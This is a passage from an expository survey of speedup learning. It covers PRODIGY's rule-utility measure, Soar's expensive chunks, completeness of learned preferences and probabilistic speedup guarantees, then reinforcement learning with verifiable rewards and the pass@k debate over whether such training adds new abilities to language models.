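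PRODIGY made the comparison by estimating three quantities for each rule, which Holder and Chaudhry, in *Simple Selection of Utile Control Rules in Speedup Learning*, list as application cost, frequency and savings. Minton's measure combines them as follows:

utility = (average saving × frequency of application) − average matching cost

The frequency is the share of tests in which the rule applies, and the matching cost is the time that one test takes. Suppose a rule saves 100 milliseconds when it applies, applies in 2% of tests and takes 3 milliseconds to test. Its utility is 100 × 0.02 − 3 = −1, so the program loses an average of 1 millisecond per test. The program would run faster without the rule, even though the rule is correct and saves time whenever it applies.

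The same rule would be worth keeping if it applied in 4% of tests, or if someone rewrote it so that each test took only 1 millisecond. Its value therefore depends on which problems come up and how the program stores it, neither of which affects whether the rule is true.

Gratch and DeJong (1992) emphasise in *COMPOSER* that a rule's value also depends on which other rules the program has. Suppose two rules each save 100 milliseconds when they apply, apply in 5% of tests and take 3 milliseconds to test. Either rule alone saves an average of 5 milliseconds per test, for a net gain of 2. If both apply in the same situations and the program always tests both, together they still save only 5 milliseconds on average but take 6 to test, so a program that evaluated each rule separately would keep both and run more slowly.

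Even a rule that is quick to test can cause a great deal of extra search. Tadepalli and Natarajan's *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions* cites a theorem by Subramanian and Hunter about programs that prove goals from rules. Adding one redundant rule, which the program can check in constant time, may increase the total time exponentially because it adds another way to attempt each goal. If there are two ways to proceed at each of 20 steps instead of one, the program may have to explore 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths instead of a single path.

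### The PRODIGY experiments

Minton tested PRODIGY on three kinds of problem: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a machine shop. *Book Review* (Zito-Wolf, 1991) describes the experiments, which Minton reported in a book. They used several hundred randomly generated problems and had three phases. PRODIGY first learned rules from selected training problems. It then solved more problems without learning new rules, while measuring the utility of its existing rules and discarding those that took more time than they saved. Finally, Minton tested it on problems of gradually increasing difficulty.

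The learned rules made PRODIGY two to three times faster, close to the speedup from hand-written rules. PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated, and it shortened rules to make them faster to test. Both discarding bad rules and shortening rules were critical to its performance. In two of the three domains, PRODIGY did better than a program that learned macro-operators, which are stored sequences of steps.

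A factor of two or three is modest for rules meant to cut down a search. If a rule removes options at every step, the saving should grow exponentially with the length of the solution, as it did in the earlier calculation for LEX. Zito-Wolf found no clear pattern of this kind in the published results, though some examples in the book showed it. Minton also helped the training by arranging the problems from easy to hard, because simpler problems tended to produce better rules, and the experimenters supplied extra knowledge about each domain for the rewriting step.

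Most of PRODIGY's useful rules came from failed choices or from goals that interfered with one another, rather than from successes. In *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, Etzioni (1990) attributes PRODIGY's results to the structure of the explanations. The program depended on finding nonrecursive explanations, which don't repeat the same reasoning an indefinite number of times. Zito-Wolf notes that explanations of success tend to be recursive and explanations of failure do not.

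For example, suppose a robot must reach the bottom block of a tower. An explanation of how it succeeded repeats the same argument for each block it had to remove. A rule based on a tower of five blocks therefore has conditions for all five and doesn't cover a tower of six. By contrast, explaining why the robot can't pick up a block while holding another takes one step, however many blocks there are. The resulting rule is short and quick to test, and it applies often.

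Etzioni also wrote a program, STATIC, that searched the problem definition for such explanations without solving any training problems. It matched PRODIGY's performance in all of Minton's domains. This result strongly supports Dietterich's classification of explanation-based learning as symbol-level learning. If a program can get the same benefit without training problems, those problems can't have supplied any necessary knowledge about the domain.

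The amount of practice also matters. Holder and Chaudhry had a program keep every rule it learned, and counted the matching operations it needed to solve a separate set of test problems. In one experiment, the program parsed sentences, starting from 14 rules. Over 90 trials, the average number of operations rose after the first training problem, fell to a minimum after the fourth, and then climbed steadily until the eighteenth. In an artificial domain based on family relationships, the minimum came after three problems.

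They compare this pattern to overfitting, in which a program learns accidental features of its training examples. In one of their blocks experiments, rules learned from the harder problems interfered with solving the easier ones. The simplest remedy is to stop learning when performance on a separate set of problems gets worse. Holder and Chaudhry acknowledge that this set may have to be large, and they had no theory to predict where the minimum would fall.

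### Expensive chunks in Soar

A single learned rule can also take enough computing time to slow a system down. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, studied this in Soar, whose learned rules are called chunks, by comparing runs before and after chunking on eight tasks. An "action" here is the smallest step in Soar's problem solving, and the times include only matching, the process by which Soar finds which rules apply.

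| Task | Reduction in actions | Increase in time per action | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 11.6 times | 1.1 times | 10.3 |
| Water jug | 9.1 times | 1.8 times | 5.2 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2 times | 1.2 times | 5.2 |
| Farmer | 11.1 times | 2.2 times | 5.0 |
| Eight puzzle | 6.5 times | 7 times | 0.99 |
| Grid | 13.5 times | 17 times | 0.85 |
| Two queens | 5.2 times | 17 times | 0.32 |
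| Magic square | 6.6 times | 25 times | 0.25 |

After chunking, Soar needed far fewer actions on all eight tasks, but it took longer overall on the last four. The magic square took four times as long, although Soar had added only five chunks. An observer would therefore conclude that Soar had improved on those four tasks if its budget were set in actions, but that it had got worse if the budget were set in seconds.

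The time needed to match a rule depends on how many ways its conditions might match. Suppose a chunk tests whether a robot can get from one point to another in six moves, with one condition for each move. If every point on the map connects to four others, the matcher may have to build 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,460 partial matches to test this one rule. Tambe and colleagues found that each partial match takes roughly constant time. Matching a chunk is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

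Soar might have found the original six-move route quickly because it had other rules for which direction to try first. Chunking leaves these preferences out of the new rule, and Soar can't use them while matching the rule, because matching is a fixed process that its knowledge doesn't control. A search that once followed a single route then becomes a search through all routes of that length, within what counts as one step in Soar.

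Tambe and colleagues' solution was to make Soar's rule language less expressive, so that the time needed to match a chunk could grow only linearly. If a map could record only one connection from each point, for example, the matcher would have only one route to follow. Programmers must then find another way to represent a map with branching routes. The restriction guarantees that chunks can be tested quickly, though they may still not be useful.

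Kim and Rosenbloom, in *Bounding the cost of learned rules*, instead blame the learning procedure. They call a rule expensive if using it takes more computation than the problem solving from which the program learned it. They argue that the learning algorithm adds this extra computation unnecessarily and that a better algorithm could avoid it.

Researchers had given Soar several dozen tasks, and only the four in the table produced expensive chunks. But a designer who doesn't know in advance which tasks will produce them can't promise that learning will make the system faster.

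A system that slows down may also solve fewer problems within a time limit. *A Unified Framework for Planning and Learning* (Langley and Allen, 1995) describes DAEDALUS, a planner that stored its past solutions in a growing memory and consulted them to choose its next step. Learning reduced the amount of search and improved the plans, but retrieval became slower and the planner solved fewer problems. A count of solved problems doesn't show whether a program can no longer find a solution or just ran out of time. Raising the limit could show which, since extra time helps only if the program can still find the solution.

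### Ordering options and removing them

A learned rule can make a solution unreachable if it removes options. PRODIGY had three kinds of rule. A preference rule puts one option ahead of another, a rejection rule removes an option, and a selection rule keeps the options it names and removes the rest. Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues (1995) state in *Integrating Planning and Learning* that PRODIGY must consider every alternative at every decision point to guarantee completeness, meaning that it finds a solution whenever one exists.

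A preference rule leaves all the alternatives available, so it would seem to be safe. But it preserves completeness only under certain conditions:

- The search was complete before the program learned the rule.
- The search returns to every postponed option after a finite amount of work.
- Nobody stops the search before it gets there.

Depth-first search, which follows one line of steps as far as it goes before trying another, can violate the second condition. Suppose an integration program learns to try the sine or cosine as u first when it integrates by parts. It turns ∫ x sin x dx into a problem containing ∫ (x²/2) cos x dx, then one containing ∫ (x³/6) sin x dx, and so on with ever higher powers of x. The choice u = x, which leads to a solution in two steps, is still on the program's list, but the program never gets back to it. If the program used to try u = x first, learning this preference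 has made it unable to solve the problem.

Breadth-first search avoids this trap. Depth-first search also avoids it if it starts with a low limit on the number of steps and raises the limit each time it fails. A fixed limit avoids the endless path too, but the search then misses every solution longer than the limit.

PRODIGY usually searched depth-first, and its first version was incomplete even before it learned anything. Veloso and colleagues explain that it could not interleave the steps of plans for different goals, so it could not solve problems that required doing part of one job, then part of another, then returning to the first. Preference rules could not fix this. For such a program, "unchanged" has to mean that it can still solve the problems it could solve before, even though those are not all the solvable problems.

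Rules that remove options are riskier. As with LEX's heuristics, every solvable problem must keep at least one solution, and checking each rule separately doesn't guarantee this. The integral ∫ 3x sin x dx has two three-step solutions. One begins by moving the 3 outside, and the other begins by integrating by parts with u = 3x. One rule might reject the first beginning because the second works, and another might reject the second because the first works. Either rule alone leaves a short solution, but together they remove both, so the program has to find a longer one or fail.

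PRODIGY rejected an option only after it had explained why the option would fail. When one goal interfered with another, it learned a preference instead, because some interference is unavoidable. A robot may have to move a box that is already in the right place to get through a door, and a rule that rejected every such move would leave it stuck. The explanation behind a rejection rule has to show that the rejected option cannot lead to a solution. Reaching the program's depth limit does not show this, because a solution may lie one step further on.

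### Preferences that carry part of the specification

Chunking leaves preferences out on the assumption that they affect only efficiency. If a programmer has used a preference to enforce a requirement, the resulting chunk will be over-general, meaning it applies in situations where its conclusion is wrong.

Suppose a robot must take a box out of a room without touching wet paint, and the programmer expresses this as a preference for dry doors over wet ones. The right door is wet, so Soar uses a subgoal to choose the left one. The trace of that reasoning includes the widths of the box and the left doorway but omits the preference, so the resulting chunk selects the left door whenever the box fits. The next day the left door is wet and the right one is dry. Soar would have chosen the right door before chunking, but now the chunk applies immediately and the robot pushes the box through wet paint.

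More time would not help, because the chunk prevents the reasoning that would have found the mistake. So by Dietterich's test, Soar's knowledge has changed. Leaving out preferences is also why the six-move chunk took so long to match. If preferences affect only efficiency, a rule that omits them is correct but may be slow; otherwise, the rule may be wrong.

LEAP, the chip-design program that learned to favour the design steps in its training examples, shows that a preference can change a system's output without making it incorrect. According to Dietterich, LEAP could produce all legal designs before training, and afterwards produced only the ones it treated as good. He classifies this as knowledge-level learning that an observer can't predict from the program's knowledge.

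LEX's heuristics also change which derivation it prints, but any correct derivation meets the goal that Dietterich attributes to LEX. Two legal chip designs, by contrast, may differ in speed, size and cost, so a customer has reason to care which one LEAP produces. If the specification required only a legal design, LEAP would meet it before and after training, and its new preferences would count as an implementation detail.

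### Probably almost unchanged

Tadepalli and Natarajan describe mathematically when a program can learn to solve problems quickly from a limited number of examples. A teacher, which may be a person or a slow search program, solves problems drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The learner receives the problems, their solutions, the goal and the operators, and must produce a solver whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Unguided search may need exponential time. A threefold speedup alone would not meet this standard.

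The user chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned solver must satisfy

P(the teacher solves the problem and the learned solver gives a different result) ≤ ε,

where the problem comes from the same distribution as the training examples. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of training runs must produce a solver that disagrees with the teacher on no more than one problem in a hundred. In the other runs, the result may be much worse.

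The number of examples needed follows from a short argument. Suppose a candidate solver disagrees with the teacher on more than a share ε of problems. The chance that it nevertheless agrees on *m* random examples is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). If there are *N* possible solvers, the chance that any bad one survives all the examples is less than N·e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

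*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln *N* + ln(1/δ)).

The learner then chooses any solver that agrees with all the examples. The argument works only if the learner's set of candidates includes one that always agrees with the teacher.

Tadepalli and Natarajan tested their theory on the eight puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame. The learner filled in a table of move sequences, each of which brings one tile from a given position to its proper place and leaves the tiles already placed where they belong. The table has 9 × 9 = 81 cells, and possible tables differ only in which cells are filled, so *N* is 2⁸¹. With ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives a bound of 585 examples. The program solved an average of 98.7% of test problems after 40 examples. The bound is much higher than most cases require because it has to cover the least favourable distribution of problems.

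Their other program, SIMPLEX, follows LEX and learns when to use each of 39 operators for integration and simplification. On sums of powers of x and simple trigonometric products, it reached 99% accuracy within 30 examples. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the teacher's, so the remaining 1% may include integrals that SIMPLEX solved in another way.

Unlike LEX, SIMPLEX doesn't search. It applies the first operator whose learned condition fits the expression, repeats this until it has solved the problem, and fails if no condition fits. It also makes each condition as narrow as the examples allow. In one illustration, SIMPLEX learns from the solutions to ∫ (sin x + x²) dx and ∫ (cos x + sin x) dx to split a sum when the first term is a sine or cosine. If it is then given ∫ (x² + sin x) dx, which is the first integral with its terms reversed, no condition fits and it fails,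 however much time it has. A brute-force search with the same operators would solve this integral easily.

Under Dietterich's definition, losing even one solvable problem changes the knowledge-level description. The framework guarantees only that the solver's behaviour is probably almost unchanged, so it doesn't guarantee symbol-level learning in his strict sense. A user can make the remaining error as small as desired by supplying more examples. In the eight puzzle, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the bound from 585 to 5,845 examples.

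The errors may also be concentrated in one kind of problem. Suppose ε is 0.05 and 4% of training problems need integration by parts. A solver that fails on all of these and solves the rest satisfies the guarantee. If the user then gives it a textbook chapter in which half the exercises need integration by parts, it fails on half the chapter. The guarantee doesn't cover this, because the exercises don't come from the training distribution.

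A designer could restore the lost solutions by keeping the slow search and running it whenever the learned solver fails. Suppose the learned solver takes 1 second, the search takes 1,000 seconds, and the learned solver fails on 1% of problems. The average time is then 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11 seconds, still about 90 times faster than search alone. The combined system can eventually solve everything the search could, so its learning is symbol-level in the strict sense, but it no longer guarantees a fast answer to every problem. It also depends on detecting when the learned solver has failed. SIMPLEX detects failure when it runs out of applicable operators, but a robot that follows an over-general chunk through the wrong door has no such signal.

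## Language models trained to find answers with less search

LEX, PRODIGY and SIMPLEX stored what they learned as rules a programmer could read. A neural network can also learn to reach answers with less search, but it stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that determine its output for each input. *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that learned to solve Sokoban puzzles by imitating a search program and then learned to shorten its own searches.

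In Sokoban, a worker pushes boxes onto docks, and one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The search program used A*, a standard method that keeps a list of positions it could explore next. For each position, A* adds the number of moves taken to reach it to an estimate of the moves still needed, then explores the position with the lowest total. If the estimates are never too high, A* finds a shortest solution whenever one exists.

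The researchers first ran A* on many puzzles and wrote out each run as a sequence of tokens, the units of text that such a network reads and writes. Each sequence listed the positions that A* had added to its list or explored, and ended with the solution. The network learned to write such a sequence for a new puzzle. It then wrote 32 sequences for each training puzzle. The shortest of these replaced the original if it was shorter than the original and ended in an optimal solution. The researchers then trained the network further on the new set. They called the network that resulted from three such rounds Searchformer.

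The network that only imitated A* solved 92.5% of 200 new test puzzles, and 90.8% optimally. Searchformer solved 95.5%, and 93.7% optimally. On the puzzles it solved optimally, its searches were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*.

Dietterich wrote decades before such networks existed, so applying his classes to them is an inference. The shorter searches look like LEX's improvement, since the network reaches the same solutions in fewer steps. But A* would eventually solve every solvable puzzle, while Searchformer fails to solve about one in twenty. In this respect it resembles SIMPLEX, which was fast but failed on some problems that a slow search could solve. Searchformer does solve slightly more puzzles than its own earlier version. Counting steps also leaves out the computation each step takes, and a network with 45 million weights does millions of calculations to write a single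 token. Lehnert and colleagues acknowledge that simple symbolic solvers can easily solve these puzzles.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Training Searchformer required a search program to imitate, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) requires only a program that can check final answers. Developers use RLVR to train language models, which write text one token at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two attempts at the same problem can differ.

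One round of training goes as follows:

1. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a programming task with tests.
2. It writes a group of attempts, often eight, each containing some reasoning and a final answer.
3. A checking program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
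5. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

The next round uses the adjusted model. A popular version of this method, GRPO, calculates the fourth step as

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If one attempt in eight is right, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6, and each wrong one gets about −0.38. If all eight attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the weights.

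Like the referee in the number-guessing game, the checker has information that the model may lack, so this training could add knowledge in Dietterich's sense. But the model has to produce a right answer before GRPO can reward it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of eight attempts contains a success only 7.7% of the time. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports an experiment in a small artificial world where an agent could learn to use a new action. During training, the agent discovered the action only when enough groups were likely to contain a success that used it. Below that threshold, training strengthened the agent's existing habits. The experiment has not yet been repeated with a large pretrained model.

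### Measuring success over many attempts

A higher score after training could mean that the model solves new problems, or that it more often solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these cases with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@k thus describes what the model can do with limited resources, measured here by the number of attempts.

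Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k answers that contain only wrong ones. For example, suppose two of ten answers are right and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three answers, and 56 of them include no right answer, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Putting c/n in place of p in the simpler formula would give 49%. Such estimates are too low on average, which is why researchers use the version with combinations.

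A model can improve at k = 1 and get worse at large k. Suppose training raises the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 60% on one problem, and lowers it from 0.5% to 0% on another. The table shows the average over the two problems.

| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75% | 30% |
| 10 | 7.2% | 50% |
| 64 | 37% | 50% |
| 96 | 50% | 50% |
| 256 | 82% | 50% |

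Before training, the model has a 92% chance of solving the first problem within 256 attempts and a 72% chance of solving the second. After training, it almost always solves the first within ten attempts but never solves the second. Training makes the model much better for a user who makes one attempt but worse for one who can make and check 256.

A success rate of 0 is hard to distinguish from one of 0.5%, because a model that succeeds on 0.5% of attempts has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row. A problem that appears to have become solvable or unsolvable may therefore have the same success rate as before.

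### The case that training only makes answers cheaper

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The models had 7 to 32 billion weights, and the number of answers sampled per problem, k, went up to 1,024. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them at large k. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, one 32-billion-weight base model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128.

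In a more controlled experiment, they trained a 7-billion-weight model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain at one attempt came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss at 256 attempts came later. Yue and colleagues also tried six training algorithms. Three ended with a pass@256 slightly above the base model's on the same test, and the best reached 69.7% while raising pass@1 to 28.0%. So RLVR doesn't always reduce the number of problems a model can solve with many attempts. These three results are close to symbol-level learning, because the models need far fewer attempts to succeed while pass@256 hardly changes.

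Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved, since models with similar totals can solve different problems. Of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

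They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, using perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each token of a text. The base model's perplexity on these solutions was low, comparable to its perplexity on the solutions it tended to write itself. This suggests that training made the model favor solutions the base model could already write, but the test covered only two problems.

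By contrast, a model distilled by training on a stronger model's solutions beat its base at every plotted value of k. In Dietterich's terms, distillation looks more like adding new facts to a database, because the stronger model's solutions can contain methods that the base model would rarely or never produce.

Training on one problem can make another harder because the same weights handle both. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) represents this with a fixed list of solution methods that the model applies across problems. Suppose the model uses method A on one attempt in 60 and method B on the rest. Method A solves the first problem in the table above 60% of the time, and method B solves the second 0.5% of the time. Neither method solves the other problem. At the start, the model solves the first problem on 1% of attempts and the second on about 0.5%. Method A earns more reward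 on average, so training moves nearly all the probability to it, and the model's success rate on the second problem falls close to zero.

Liu proves that if each method solves some problems that no other method can, every change that raises average success lowers success on at least one problem. The loss is avoidable if one method is at least as good as every other on every problem, or if a method that is nearly as good everywhere can replace the specialised ones. Liu concludes that reinforcement can't widen the range of problems a model can solve. But this conclusion follows partly from assuming a fixed list of methods, which rules out the possibility that training creates a new one.

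### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k gives base models credit for lucky answers. On AIME, for example, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that printed random numbers in this range would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right within 1,024 attempts.

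They therefore count an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct, and put this smaller count into the usual formula. They call the result CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They compared a 32-billion-weight base model with a trained version. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence, because the organisers released those problems after the base model's training data ended.

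The difference was less clear on easier tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva was too different from the training problems, since it includes physics and its answers take a freer form.

The measure also depends on how accurately the reasoning is judged. There were too many solutions for people to read, so Wen and colleagues used another language model as the judge and confirmed some of its decisions on difficult problems by hand. Like lucky answers, the judge's mistakes can add up over many attempts. If a base model produces 50 lucky answers to a problem and the judge has an independent 1% chance of approving each one by mistake, there is a 39% chance that it approves at least one. The researchers had the judge check each solution several times, and the trained model still did better than the base model on AIME when solutions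 had to pass every check.

Yue and colleagues had already checked some of the solutions by hand for lucky answers. Their base model solved 25 of the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics, and for 24 of these they found at least one solution with correct reasoning. They also found such a solution for five of the six hard AIME 2024 problems that they could judge. Luck therefore can't explain most of the base model's success on the school problems, but six AIME problems are too few to settle the dispute about harder ones. Programming problems provide a better check, because a program is unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found that the curves crossed there too, but Wen and colleagues cite another group whose trained model kept its lead on a later set of programming problems.

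RLVR can favour correct reasoning even though its rewards depend only on answers. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest use flawed reasoning and reach it 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Attempts with correct reasoning average 0.64 above this and flawed attempts 0.16 below it, so training makes correct reasoning more likely. Wen and colleagues prove that this holds in general, assuming large groups of attempts and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does.

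The result holds only on average, because an attempt that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning still gets a full reward. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model eventually answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but many of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

### Problems gained and problems lost

A model whose pass@256 falls may still solve some problems it couldn't before, but fewer than it has lost. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) retested a 7-billion-weight model throughout training on the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model began solving some of them early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of other problems. A few of these changes may be due to chance, for the reason given earlier.

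They attribute the losses to standard training continuing on problems the model can already solve, which concentrates probability on a few solutions. With eight attempts per problem, a problem solved even once has an estimated success rate of at least 1/8. At that rate, 256 attempts will almost certainly include another success, so further practice can't noticeably raise pass@256. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

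Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. A model would learn nothing from these problems under standard GRPO, but their method gives every wrong attempt a negative reward. This makes the wrong solutions less likely and leaves more probability for others, some of which may be right. After this training, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests.

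They then developed a method that concentrates training on problems with few or no successes. On OlympiadBench, the method raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 at 78.5%, while ordinary training with another common algorithm reduced pass@256 to 68.7%. On AIME 2025, the new method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. These results count against the idea that RLVR must reduce breadth to improve reliability. However, they come from a single training set and models with 7 billion weights, and on some tests the method raised pass@1 less than standard training did.

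According to Wen and colleagues, researchers on ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged training, argued that earlier experiments trained models too briefly or on too narrow a range of problems. Wen and colleagues say these researchers found new patterns of reasoning after long training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) also lists work reporting that prolonged training, or training on a planned sequence of problems, can move the limit set by the base model. Yue, Chen and their colleagues found that longer training reduced pass@256, but their experiments used only mathematics, so they don't test whether long training on more varied problems would help.

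Problems that require a model to gather information may also leave more room for new abilities. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model has to search for the director's name and then for that person's nationality. If it may search only once per attempt, extra attempts don't help, because no attempt can use another's result. Zhai and colleagues therefore limit both the number of attempts and the number of searches in each. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, each with up to five rounds of searching.

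| Type of problem (100 each) | Base model | Trained model | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The training included no mathematics, so the first row roughly shows how many problems change status for reasons unrelated to new ability. If gains and losses were equally likely, five or more gains among six changes would happen 11% of the time. The two search rows together have ten gains among twelve changes. A result at least this good would happen by chance about 2% of the time, so there is probably a real gain, though a small one.

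Zhai and colleagues conclude that training taught the model new capabilities. They also explain the gain as a shift among the base model's existing strategies, toward those that make better use of the retrieved information. Whether the change counts as a new ability or an adjustment to old ones can therefore depend on whether it is measured by problems solved in 64 attempts or described by strategy.

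Training on worked examples for the same 200 problems instead reduced the number of third-type problems solved from 77 to 73. Outside examples therefore don't always widen what a model can do, although Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a much stronger model did.

### Finishing in time

Models' responses are also limited in length, and a model that reaches the limit before giving an answer scores zero, even if its reasoning was going well. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain from training comes from finishing within the limit. The study covers 20 publicly released models and the models they were trained from, which already wrote long reasoning before RLVR.

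A model's score is the share of attempts it finishes multiplied by the share of finished attempts that are right. Suppose a base model finishes 50% of its attempts and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 30%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 70% of those right, for a score of 63%. Yang attributes 0.4 × 0.7 = 28 points of the gain to finishing and 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 points to reliability. A third part, called reach, covers problems that one model solves and the other gets wrong in all eight attempts despite finishing every one. Problems that only the base model solves count against the trained model.

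At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, whether a model finished within the limit accounted for 82% of the changes in score. A longer limit removed much of the trained models' advantage. On problems where training had helped at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the base models 44%, but the base models scored 80% when they could write up to 64,000 tokens. On problems selected similarly at 8,000 tokens, a longer limit raised the base models' score from 38% to 59%, still below the trained models' 65%. Where the base models already had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain from training was in reliability.

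Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of problems. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only about five of these wins (3.5%) held up after more sampling or a reading of the solutions. Yang also tested a later version of ProRL on physics and found that, at the limit used in its training, nearly all its gain came from finishing.

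This is the clearest case of training that resembles LEX's. The trained model finds an answer within a token limit that the base model exceeds, and the base model often finds it too if given more tokens. The evidence on whether training lets the model solve new problems is weaker. A base model that fails a problem eight times may still be able to solve it, and the main physics set included only problems that a related model could sometimes solve, which made new abilities harder to find. Yang checked the result on 671 physics problems without this restriction.

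Training can make a large difference by changing only a few choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a base model wrote each solution, but the trained model's top token replaced its own wherever the two differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. The trained model's preferences acted much like LEX's heuristics, which changed which step LEX chose without changing the steps available.

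However, changing a few choices can make a solution easy to find when the base model would almost never find it. If a solution depends on 20 particular choices and the base model makes each with probability ½, it makes all 20 on about one attempt in a million. A user limited to 256 attempts would reasonably say that the trained model can solve the problem and the base model can't. The same experiment also tried making the base model's likely solutions even likelier, without using the trained model. This did not consistently recover the gain on AIME, so training had done more there than increase the probability of solutions that were already likely.

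### Why unlimited sampling settles nothing

Asking what LEX could do with unlimited time was useful because some integrals were beyond any search with its operators. A language model normally has no such limit, because it gives every token a nonzero probability at every step, and therefore every finite string as well. If it samples forever, it will eventually print every finite string, including a correct solution to any problem that has one.

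This is true before and after training, and also of a program that picks tokens at random. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and only one string of 100 tokens counts as correct, the random program needs 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts on average. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that their base models found solutions within 128 or 1,024 attempts. Zhai and colleagues define what a model can solve by letting the number of attempts go to infinity. That definition would include nearly everything, but their results depend on the 64 attempts they made.

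Some samplers make certain strings impossible. Yue et al. and Chen et al. used a setting that keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, enough to make up 95% of the probability, and discards the rest. If every correct solution needs a discarded token, the model will never produce a correct solution. But a user can change this setting without retraining the model, so what the model can produce with unlimited attempts depends partly on the sampler.

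A system can also print a correct solution without recognising it. LEX could detect that it had solved an integral because no integral sign was left. A language model that samples forever also prints every wrong answer, so something has to pick out the correct one. If a checker does this, the model and checker together eventually solve every problem that the checker can check. By Dietterich's test of computational closure, the combined system has the same knowledge before and after training, and training only reduces the number of attempts. On the first problem in the worked example, the average falls from 100 attempts to fewer than two.

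Without a checker, the user might take the answer that appears most often. With unlimited samples, this is the model's most probable answer. Suppose that before training, the right answer to the first problem has a probability of 1% and some wrong answer has 5%. The most common answer will then be a wrong one. After training, the right answer has a probability of 60% and becomes the most common. More time could not have corrected the untrained model, so by the same test, training has changed what this system knows.

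The classification therefore depends on whether the checker is part of the system, just as how LEX was classified depended on where the observer drew the system's boundary. The number of attempts should also match how people will use the model. A programmer with automatic tests might run 256 attempts and keep any program that passes, so pass@256 is relevant. Someone who asks a medical question usually sees one answer and can't check it, so pass@1 is more relevant.

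## Neural networks that change inside while outputs stay the same

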